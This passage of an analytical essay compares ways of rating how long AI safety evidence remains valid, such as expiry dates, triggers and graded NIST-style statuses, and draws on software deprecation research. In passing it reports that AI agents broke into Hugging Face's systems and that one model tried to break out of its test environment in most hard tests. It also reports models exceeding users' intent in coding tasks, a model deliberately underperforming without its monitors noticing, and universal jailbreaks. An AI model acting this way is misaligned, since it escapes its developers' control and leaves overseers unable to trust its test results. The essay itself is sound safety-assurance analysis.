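An alignment audit tests whether a model acts within the limits its developers and users intend. The July system card includes results of this kind. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though OpenAI found that the absolute rates were low.

OpenAI built another test after AI agents running a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave models the benchmark's hardest tasks and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

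An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, because the newer model behaved better. The next version could just as easily behave worse. An audit of one model should be disallowed from the start as evidence about its successor. Giving the audit an expiry date would be misleading, because people might assume that an audit from last month still covers a model released yesterday.

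The new results didn't make the July findings about GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks false, but anyone who had used those findings to argue that the model would stay within its limits on very hard hacking tasks would have had to stop. The model hadn't changed and the audit was less than two months old, but an incident and a better test had shown that the audit covered less than people might have assumed. Both are triggers, and a three-month expiry would have come too late for either.

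A weakness in a monitoring method could affect many audits at once. In tests where researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI didn't report the model doing this on its own initiative. If somebody caught a model underperforming on its own initiative, assessors would have to review every audit that relied on the same kind of monitoring, including audits of other models, because good results might no longer be evidence of good behaviour.

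A date is still somewhat useful for alignment audits. A company may keep the same model for a year while giving it new tools, longer tasks and access to more of its systems. Each change may be too small to trigger a review, but a scheduled review gives somebody a reason to assess their combined effect.

### A safeguard test that a new attack defeats

Safeguard tests are the closest AI equivalent to the evidence behind an algorithm's rating, because both consist mainly of failed attacks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards for many different requests.

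Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak the day after the tests end, and it reliably gets serious help with hacking. With a three-month expiry, the tests would remain acceptable for another 91 days while anyone could use the jailbreak. A shorter expiry would help only if the company had to test almost every day. A reported attack therefore has to trigger the change, and the evidence should lose that status as soon as someone reproduces the attack.

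The old tests would then move to legacy use. The safeguards already had this flaw when the company released the model, but nobody involved knew about it, so the tests still explain the release. If the company had known about the jailbreak and left it out of the tests, the tests would be disallowed.

Fixing the flaw shouldn't restore the old rating. A retest with the same jailbreak shows the attack no longer works, but a slightly different one might, and the fix may have weakened something else. Evidence about repaired safeguards needs to come from both repeating the attacks found in earlier rounds and running new automated searches, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

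The trigger can't be just any successful prompt, though, because then no safeguard test would ever be acceptable. In OpenAI's tests of requests for forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters, may catch some of the rest. The assessor has to decide in advance how reliable and how harmful an attack must be to count. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could provide that threshold.

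A trigger also fails if the person who finds the jailbreak keeps it secret. Scheduled retests with the latest attack tools give the developer some chance of finding it independently, so an expiry date is a useful backup.

### Records that make an old result usable

In December, an auditor might ask the head of security why the hospital postponed the night staff. The answer depends on records from July. A file that said only "AI can't break into hardened networks (OpenAI, 2026)" would be almost worthless, since the auditor couldn't tell which model it referred to or whether someone wrote it before or after GPT-6 Astra came out.

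| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts |
| Tools, starting access and safeguards | On Zero Energy, the models had extra access by mistake, and their safeguards were off |
| Effort | In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) |
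| Test dates and publication date | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published on 1 December |
| Version of the test | A benchmark can gain or lose tasks while keeping its name |

The last row is easy to overlook. In the July system card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, or about 10 per cent. When Irregular compared it with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15 per cent. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved by half, but the set of challenges had also changed.

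Results on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks are similarly hard to interpret. In the spring, The Decoder reported a 71.4 per cent success rate for GPT-5.5, but the July card gave 85 per cent, plus or minus 11.6 points. Chance could explain much of the difference, and so could a change in the tasks or the model. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent versions of older models and may differ from those it published before. Without fuller records, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

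Effort should include the number of attempts as well as the time and computing allowed for each, because "the model failed" could mean one failed attempt or a hundred. Assessors should also keep the logs of failed runs, because a model that stops at step 21 of 23 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 2. In July, the hospital could have learned from that detail that its evidence might be out of date within a year.

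The auditor also needs proof that nobody wrote or improved the file afterwards. A trusted timestamp or a protected log can provide it, as with old signatures. The hospital should store the test record with the decision, the name of whoever made it and the claim it depended on. When the evidence is next downgraded, the hospital can use the same file to find which decisions to reopen.

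## Would graded statuses work better than valid or invalid?

The argument for grading safety evidence as NIST grades algorithms has five premises:

1. Evidence weakens by degrees.
2. People can foresee part of the weakening well enough to put a date on it.
3. The same evidence can be good enough for one use but not for another.
4. A middle status gets people to replace weak evidence in time.
5. A competent and independent body can assign the statuses.

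Each is true of some evidence. The fourth matters most, and the best data on it come from software rather than AI.

### Gradual and sudden failure

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some public model can break into a certain kind of network. A good test of the strongest model then cuts the estimate to 3 per cent. A few weeks later a new model comes out, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is too different for the old test to apply. The estimate rises to 7.25 per cent (three quarters of 3 plus a quarter of 20). If that chance were one in two, the estimate would be 11.5 per cent. In both cases the old test still lowers the estimate, but by less than before, so neither "valid" nor "invalid" describes it well.

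Some evidence does lose its value in a day. Once a reliable universal jailbreak is circulating, last week's safeguard test no longer supports the claim that the safeguards hold. A single flaw can also undermine a whole argument. Barrett and colleagues examined their argument about hacking skills using Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. If a defeater stands, the claim it targets becomes unsupported or false, and every claim that rests on that one becomes unsupported too. The same happens if reviewers can't determine whether the defeater stands.

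Yet even this strict method has something like a middle status. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, let assessors accept a remaining doubt if they can show that its risk is negligible. A graded scheme can also handle sudden failures, provided assessors can skip the middle statuses, as NIST did with Dual_EC_DRBG. For evidence that fails this way, though, a graded scheme is no more useful than one with only "valid" and "invalid".

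### Putting a date on the weakening

NIST measures security strength in bits, which lets it convert a margin of safety into years. If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, the 16 extra bits between 112 and 128 add 24 years. There is no similar way to convert a model's failure in ten out of ten attempts. Assessors can record which step the model reached, or how long the task would take a person, but nobody knows how many months of progress separate step 21 from step 23. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety standards for cars and aircraft software define how much assurance is enough for a given risk, and that frontier AI has no such standard.

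AI progress is also too uneven for a fixed expiry date to match it closely. Suppose claims of a certain kind stay true for a year on average but are equally likely to fail on any day. With a three-month expiry, 22 per cent of them will be false before their evidence expires, and with a six-month expiry, 39 per cent. Reducing that share to 5 per cent would require an expiry period of about 19 days. The one-year average is invented, and nobody has enough data to estimate the real one.

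NIST's dates are less scientific than they look. Measuring security in bits helps NIST plan for the steady growth of computing power, but it didn't help NIST foresee the shortcuts against SHA-1 or the discoveries of December 2026. More importantly, a date can be useful without predicting anything, because it limits how long an assessor can go without checking. An annual inspection does the same for a car whose brakes could fail in any month.

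Some AI evidence ages fairly steadily. Monitoring data cover a known period, and an audit of a company's procedures becomes outdated as staff leave and software changes. For these, a date is a reasonable estimate of when the evidence will be weak. For a test of what public models can do, the date is closer to an inspection date, and for a safeguard test it is only a backup.

### Whether a separate yes or no for each use would do

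An ability test may be good enough for deciding whether to give a model to a hundred outside testers, but not for deciding whether to let anyone download it. Engineers already vary the amount of evidence they demand in this way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) starts from existing scales of this kind, such as the levels from E (low) to A (high) for aircraft software. Slides from a talk by Rushby (2017) list 62 objectives for level C and 26 for level D. Users of the same software component can also need different things from it. An abandoned package, for example, doesn't affect every project that depends on it equally, which is why Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 maintainers of open-source projects for *Designing Abandabot*.

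An assessor could do most of what grades do by listing the uses of each test result and marking each use valid or invalid. Three of the four statuses in the worked example amount to yes-or-no answers to two questions: whether the evidence may support a new decision, and whether it may explain a past one. "Legacy use", for example, is a name for one combination of answers. Shared names have some value, since readers don't have to learn each assessor's private list of uses, but only "deprecated" can't be expressed as a plain yes or no. An assessor could add a use called "decisions for which someone has signed for the risk" and mark it valid, but that would be the deprecated status under another name.

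So the third premise is true, but it supports separate ratings for each use rather than grades. The case for grades depends on whether the middle status is useful.

### What people do after a deprecation notice

Software developers have deprecated functions and packages for decades, and researchers have measured what happens afterward. "Deprecated" has a milder meaning in software than at NIST. A deprecated function or package still works, but its maker advises against using it and may later remove it, and usually nobody has to formally accept the risk of using it.

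Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2017), in *On the reaction to deprecation of clients*, studied more than 25,000 projects that used five popular Java programming interfaces (the functions a library offers to other programs). Few projects reacted when functions they used became deprecated. A wider count covers 50 Java libraries and 297,254 projects, of which 9,317 used something deprecated. In 88 per cent of cases the developers did nothing, and automated analysis found only seven projects that had switched to the replacement the library's makers recommended. Yet 69 per cent of 79 developers surveyed said they always switched to it, so a safety scheme shouldn't rely on what people say they do about warnings.

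The most detailed figures come from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (Cogo, Oliva and Hassan, 2021) found that, among packages that depend on others, 27 per cent directly used at least one deprecated release. The study then followed users of the 40 most popular deprecated releases, all of which had a notice naming a replacement. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues) compared active projects that depended on a package its maintainers had stopped working on with projects that needed an ordinary update or a security patch.

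| What users needed to do | Sample | Share who did it | Time taken by those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a newer release of the same package | Users of popular deprecated releases | 41% | Half within 22 days |
| Move to a different package | Users of popular deprecated releases | Under 6% | Half within 315 days |
| Remove an abandoned package | 2,288 projects | 18% | 13.5 months on average |
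| Install an ordinary update | 7,916 projects | 17% | 10.5 months on average |
| Install a security patch | 3,857 projects | 44% | 8.5 months on average |

The first two rows come from Cogo and colleagues and the rest from Miller and colleagues. The figure of under 6 per cent probably understates how many users switched, because it counts only moves to the named replacement and not to other packages. The last two rows leave out projects whose settings installed the new version automatically.

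Most people who could keep using the old thing did, which is consistent with the objection that a middle status encourages delay. But none of the studies compared deprecation with an immediate ban, so they can't show that the warning caused the delay. People may be just as slow without a warning, and the best evidence on notices suggests that they are slower. At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced that they were stopping as one whose maintainers had stopped without notice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). If 15 per cent of projects would have removed the package without a notice, that ratio implies about 23 per cent with one. The researchers adjusted for the projects' age, size and habits, but maintainers who post notices may also do more to help their users leave.

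People also moved much more readily when a newer release of the same package was available. The equivalent for AI evidence is rerunning an existing test on a new model, which can take days. Building a new test because the old one has become too easy is more like switching to a different package, and can take months. A deprecated status is therefore likely to work better where a replacement test already exists.

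The reason for acting seems to matter too, since security patches did far better than ordinary updates. Maintainers gave no reason in 36 per cent of npm's deprecation messages. A safety assessor who deprecates a test result should state what went wrong and how serious it is.

NIST's form of deprecation is stronger than the software form because it can end in a ban. NIST also barred new applications of three-key TDEA during the deprecated period. But a ban works only if it reaches the people it is meant for. Seven of the 50 Java libraries regularly removed their deprecated functions, and for four of those, projects still did nothing in more than 80 per cent of cases, probably because most never installed the new version. Similarly, a developer could keep citing an expired test in an old safety case unless somebody checked the citations.

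### An earlier warning and a later withdrawal

A calculation shows the benefits and drawbacks of the middle status. Suppose that paying for night staff would waste $100,000 if the claim about AI models made by the hospital in the worked example is true, and that going without them would cost the hospital $400,000 on average if the claim is false. If the only statuses are "valid" and "invalid", the assessor should withdraw the evidence once the chance that the claim is false passes 20 per cent, the point at which the expected loss is $80,000 with or without the staff.

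A deprecated status gives the assessor a third choice. It costs $10,000 in extra checking, and the warning leads the head of security to take precautions that halve the loss if the claim is false. Deprecating the evidence is now the cheapest choice when the chance that the claim is false is between 5 and 30 per cent. The hospital gets a warning at 5 per cent rather than 20, but the assessor doesn't withdraw the evidence until 30 per cent. The critics are right that a middle status delays withdrawal, but in this example the delay is worthwhile because the hospital uses the time to take precautions.

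If the warning prevented only 18 per cent of the loss, the same as the share of npm projects that removed an abandoned package, the deprecated status would be best only between about 14 and 21 per cent. If the head of security signed without reading, the deprecated status would never be best. The fourth premise therefore depends on what people have to do when they accept the risk, and a signature alone is probably not enough.

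### Who would assign the grades

NIST doesn't sell algorithms, and it can draw on attacks published by cryptographers worldwide. For AI, the developer often runs the tests, holds the monitoring data and profits from a good grade. Outside assessors such as METR and AISI have the skill to grade some of the evidence, but they depend on developers for much of their access and sometimes for permission to publish. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in a safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

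Workload is another difficulty. One rating for AES serves every federal agency for years, while a rating for a test result may cover only one model and one claim, and last only until the next release. A single body could not grade everything, so it would have to concentrate on the evidence behind claims that would be most dangerous if false.

This objection applies to any scheme that relies on judgement, since a developer that would grade its own evidence too kindly would also mark it "valid" too readily. A middle grade might make the developer more honest, because admitting that a test has weakened is easier than declaring it worthless. But the developer could also use that grade to avoid withdrawing evidence that should be withdrawn.

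NIST lets agencies be stricter than a status requires, but not more lenient. A similar rule would help here, because a developer could lower the grade of its own evidence immediately, while only an outside body could raise it. The people who learn of a problem first could then act on it, although the rule wouldn't make them want to. The fifth premise is most plausible for tests of public models, which outsiders can run themselves, and least plausible for internal monitoring data.

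### Numerical confidence

Assessors could attach a probability to each claim instead of using words. Assurance 2.0 includes this option, but only as one of four ways to examine an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, list the others as logical soundness, a search for defeaters, and an assessment of the remaining risks.

The simplest calculation assumes that the parts of an argument are independent and must all be true, and multiplies the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment with seven parts. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave almost the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total about 5 per cent. A full safety case has many more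 parts, so each would need even higher confidence.

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in the main claim of any large argument, almost regardless of how well its parts fit together. They also don't account for why an argument has several parts. If two independent tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing the same fault, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent. But multiplying the two confidences gives 81 per cent, which is lower than the 90 per cent for one test alone. The newer method uses different formulas for parts that back each other up and parts that cover different circumstances.

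Rushby reports that Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, examined 12 other proposed numerical methods and got implausible results from every one by slightly changing its inventors' own examples. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method withstands these counterexamples, but they still treat its numbers as a supplement to the logic.

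Bayesian methods start with an initial estimate and revise it as data arrive. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that showing a car rarely causes a catastrophe just by counting safe miles would take an impractical number of miles. To be 95 per cent confident that something happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses in which it never happens. Bayesian methods still need data, but they can combine different kinds and account for driving conditions.

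They can be a poor fit for attacks, however. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a row. A simple Bayesian estimate of its failure rate, with every rate considered equally likely beforehand, is about 0.01 per cent. If the next attempt succeeds, the estimate rises to about 0.02 per cent. But if that prompt works every time, anyone who has it can get past the filter at will. The calculation assumes that attempts are random draws, when an attacker would choose the prompt that works. A better model could allow for this, but only if its designers thought of it beforehand.

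### Grades against three rivals

| Design | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Cost | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid or invalid, with triggers | High | Weak if a trigger needs judgement | Low between triggers | Fast after clear proof, slow on suspicion |
| Fixed expiry dates | High | Strong on the date, weaker on renewal | Steady, even if nothing has changed | Slow |
| Numerical confidence | Low for permissions, good for comparing weak points | Weak | High | Fast for steady data, poor for new attacks |
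| Graded statuses | Fairly high | Weak if evidence can stay deprecated indefinitely | Medium to high | Fast, including on suspicion |

If a safety case has 87 per cent confidence, somebody must still decide whether that is enough. Words can be worse because people interpret them differently, as Bloomfield and Rushby note decision-makers did with the phrase "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures that left out much of the engineers' uncertainty. A status like NIST's avoids part of both problems because it defines what people may do, not how likely something is. A rule such as "no new decisions without a signature" leaves less room for argument than a label such as "low risk".

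Numbers are also the easiest to adjust without anyone noticing. In the seven-part fragment, 98 per cent confidence in each part gives 87 per cent overall, and 99.3 per cent gives 95. Nobody reviewing a single part could tell which figure was right. With triggers, developers may be tempted to argue that a new model isn't "significantly" more capable. Expiry is the hardest to game because nobody can dispute whether a date has passed, though a developer can still renew the evidence with an easy or irrelevant retest.

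Grading may not take much less time than calculating probabilities. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three such methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. They assumed, without measuring, that rating an item of evidence takes five minutes and most other choices take 30 seconds. In the fastest method, rating 132 items takes 11 of the 13 hours, and anyone assigning grades would also have to rate those items. Five minutes also seems too short for an AI test whose logs may run to millions of words.

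Certus, the method that takes the least effort, lets an assessor use both words and calculation. Its users choose from nine worded levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining them, for instance that a claim is only as credible as its weakest support. But Certus grades how strongly people believe a claim, so it would need another rule to turn a level of belief into permission to act.

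Grades can let an assessor act sooner than a binary rating with good triggers. Withdrawing evidence can halt a release or force a hospital to hire staff, so an assessor who can only withdraw it has good reason to wait for proof. Deprecating it is less disruptive, so an assessor can do it on suspicion. Once the proof arrives, the two designs are equally fast. Fixed dates don't change in response to suspicion or proof, which is why the July evidence in the worked example would still have counted after its claim stopped being true.

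### Which evidence suits grading

The first four premises hold for some kinds of evidence and not others.

| Evidence | Weakens by degrees | Can have a useful date | Depends on the use | Middle status helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | Usually | As a date for inspection | Yes | Yes, while someone retests |
| Alignment audits of one model | Sometimes, as the model gets new tools and access | As a date for inspection | Yes | Yes, if the model stays in use |
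| Safeguard tests | Rarely | As a backup only | Yes | Briefly, until someone confirms a reported attack |
| Monitoring data | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, if fresh data are on the way |
| Audits of company procedures | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A middle status is easiest to justify for ability tests, because they lose value gradually and outsiders can often repeat them. It is hardest to justify for safeguard tests. A developer that relies mainly on safeguards would gain little from four statuses and more from a fast way to receive and confirm reports of attacks.

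### Grades without dates

The arguments for grades and for dates are largely separate. Grades help only if evidence loses value gradually and people act on warnings. Dates help only if someone can say when evidence will be too old, or at least when to review it. The EU code's six-month updates are an example of dates without grades.

But a deprecated status with no end date would be much like npm's, which lets people keep using deprecated packages for years. The npm registry didn't record when a package became deprecated, and Cogo and colleagues recommend adding that date and a measure of severity. A deprecated test result needs both, as well as a deadline for replacing or withdrawing it.

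A deadline such as "deprecated on 1 December, to be replaced or withdrawn by 1 March" only limits how long people may rely on evidence they already know is weak. The right length depends on how long a replacement takes, which an assessor can estimate far better than the date of the next breakthrough. "Acceptable until 31 March" would instead require a forecast of what models will be able to do by the end of March.
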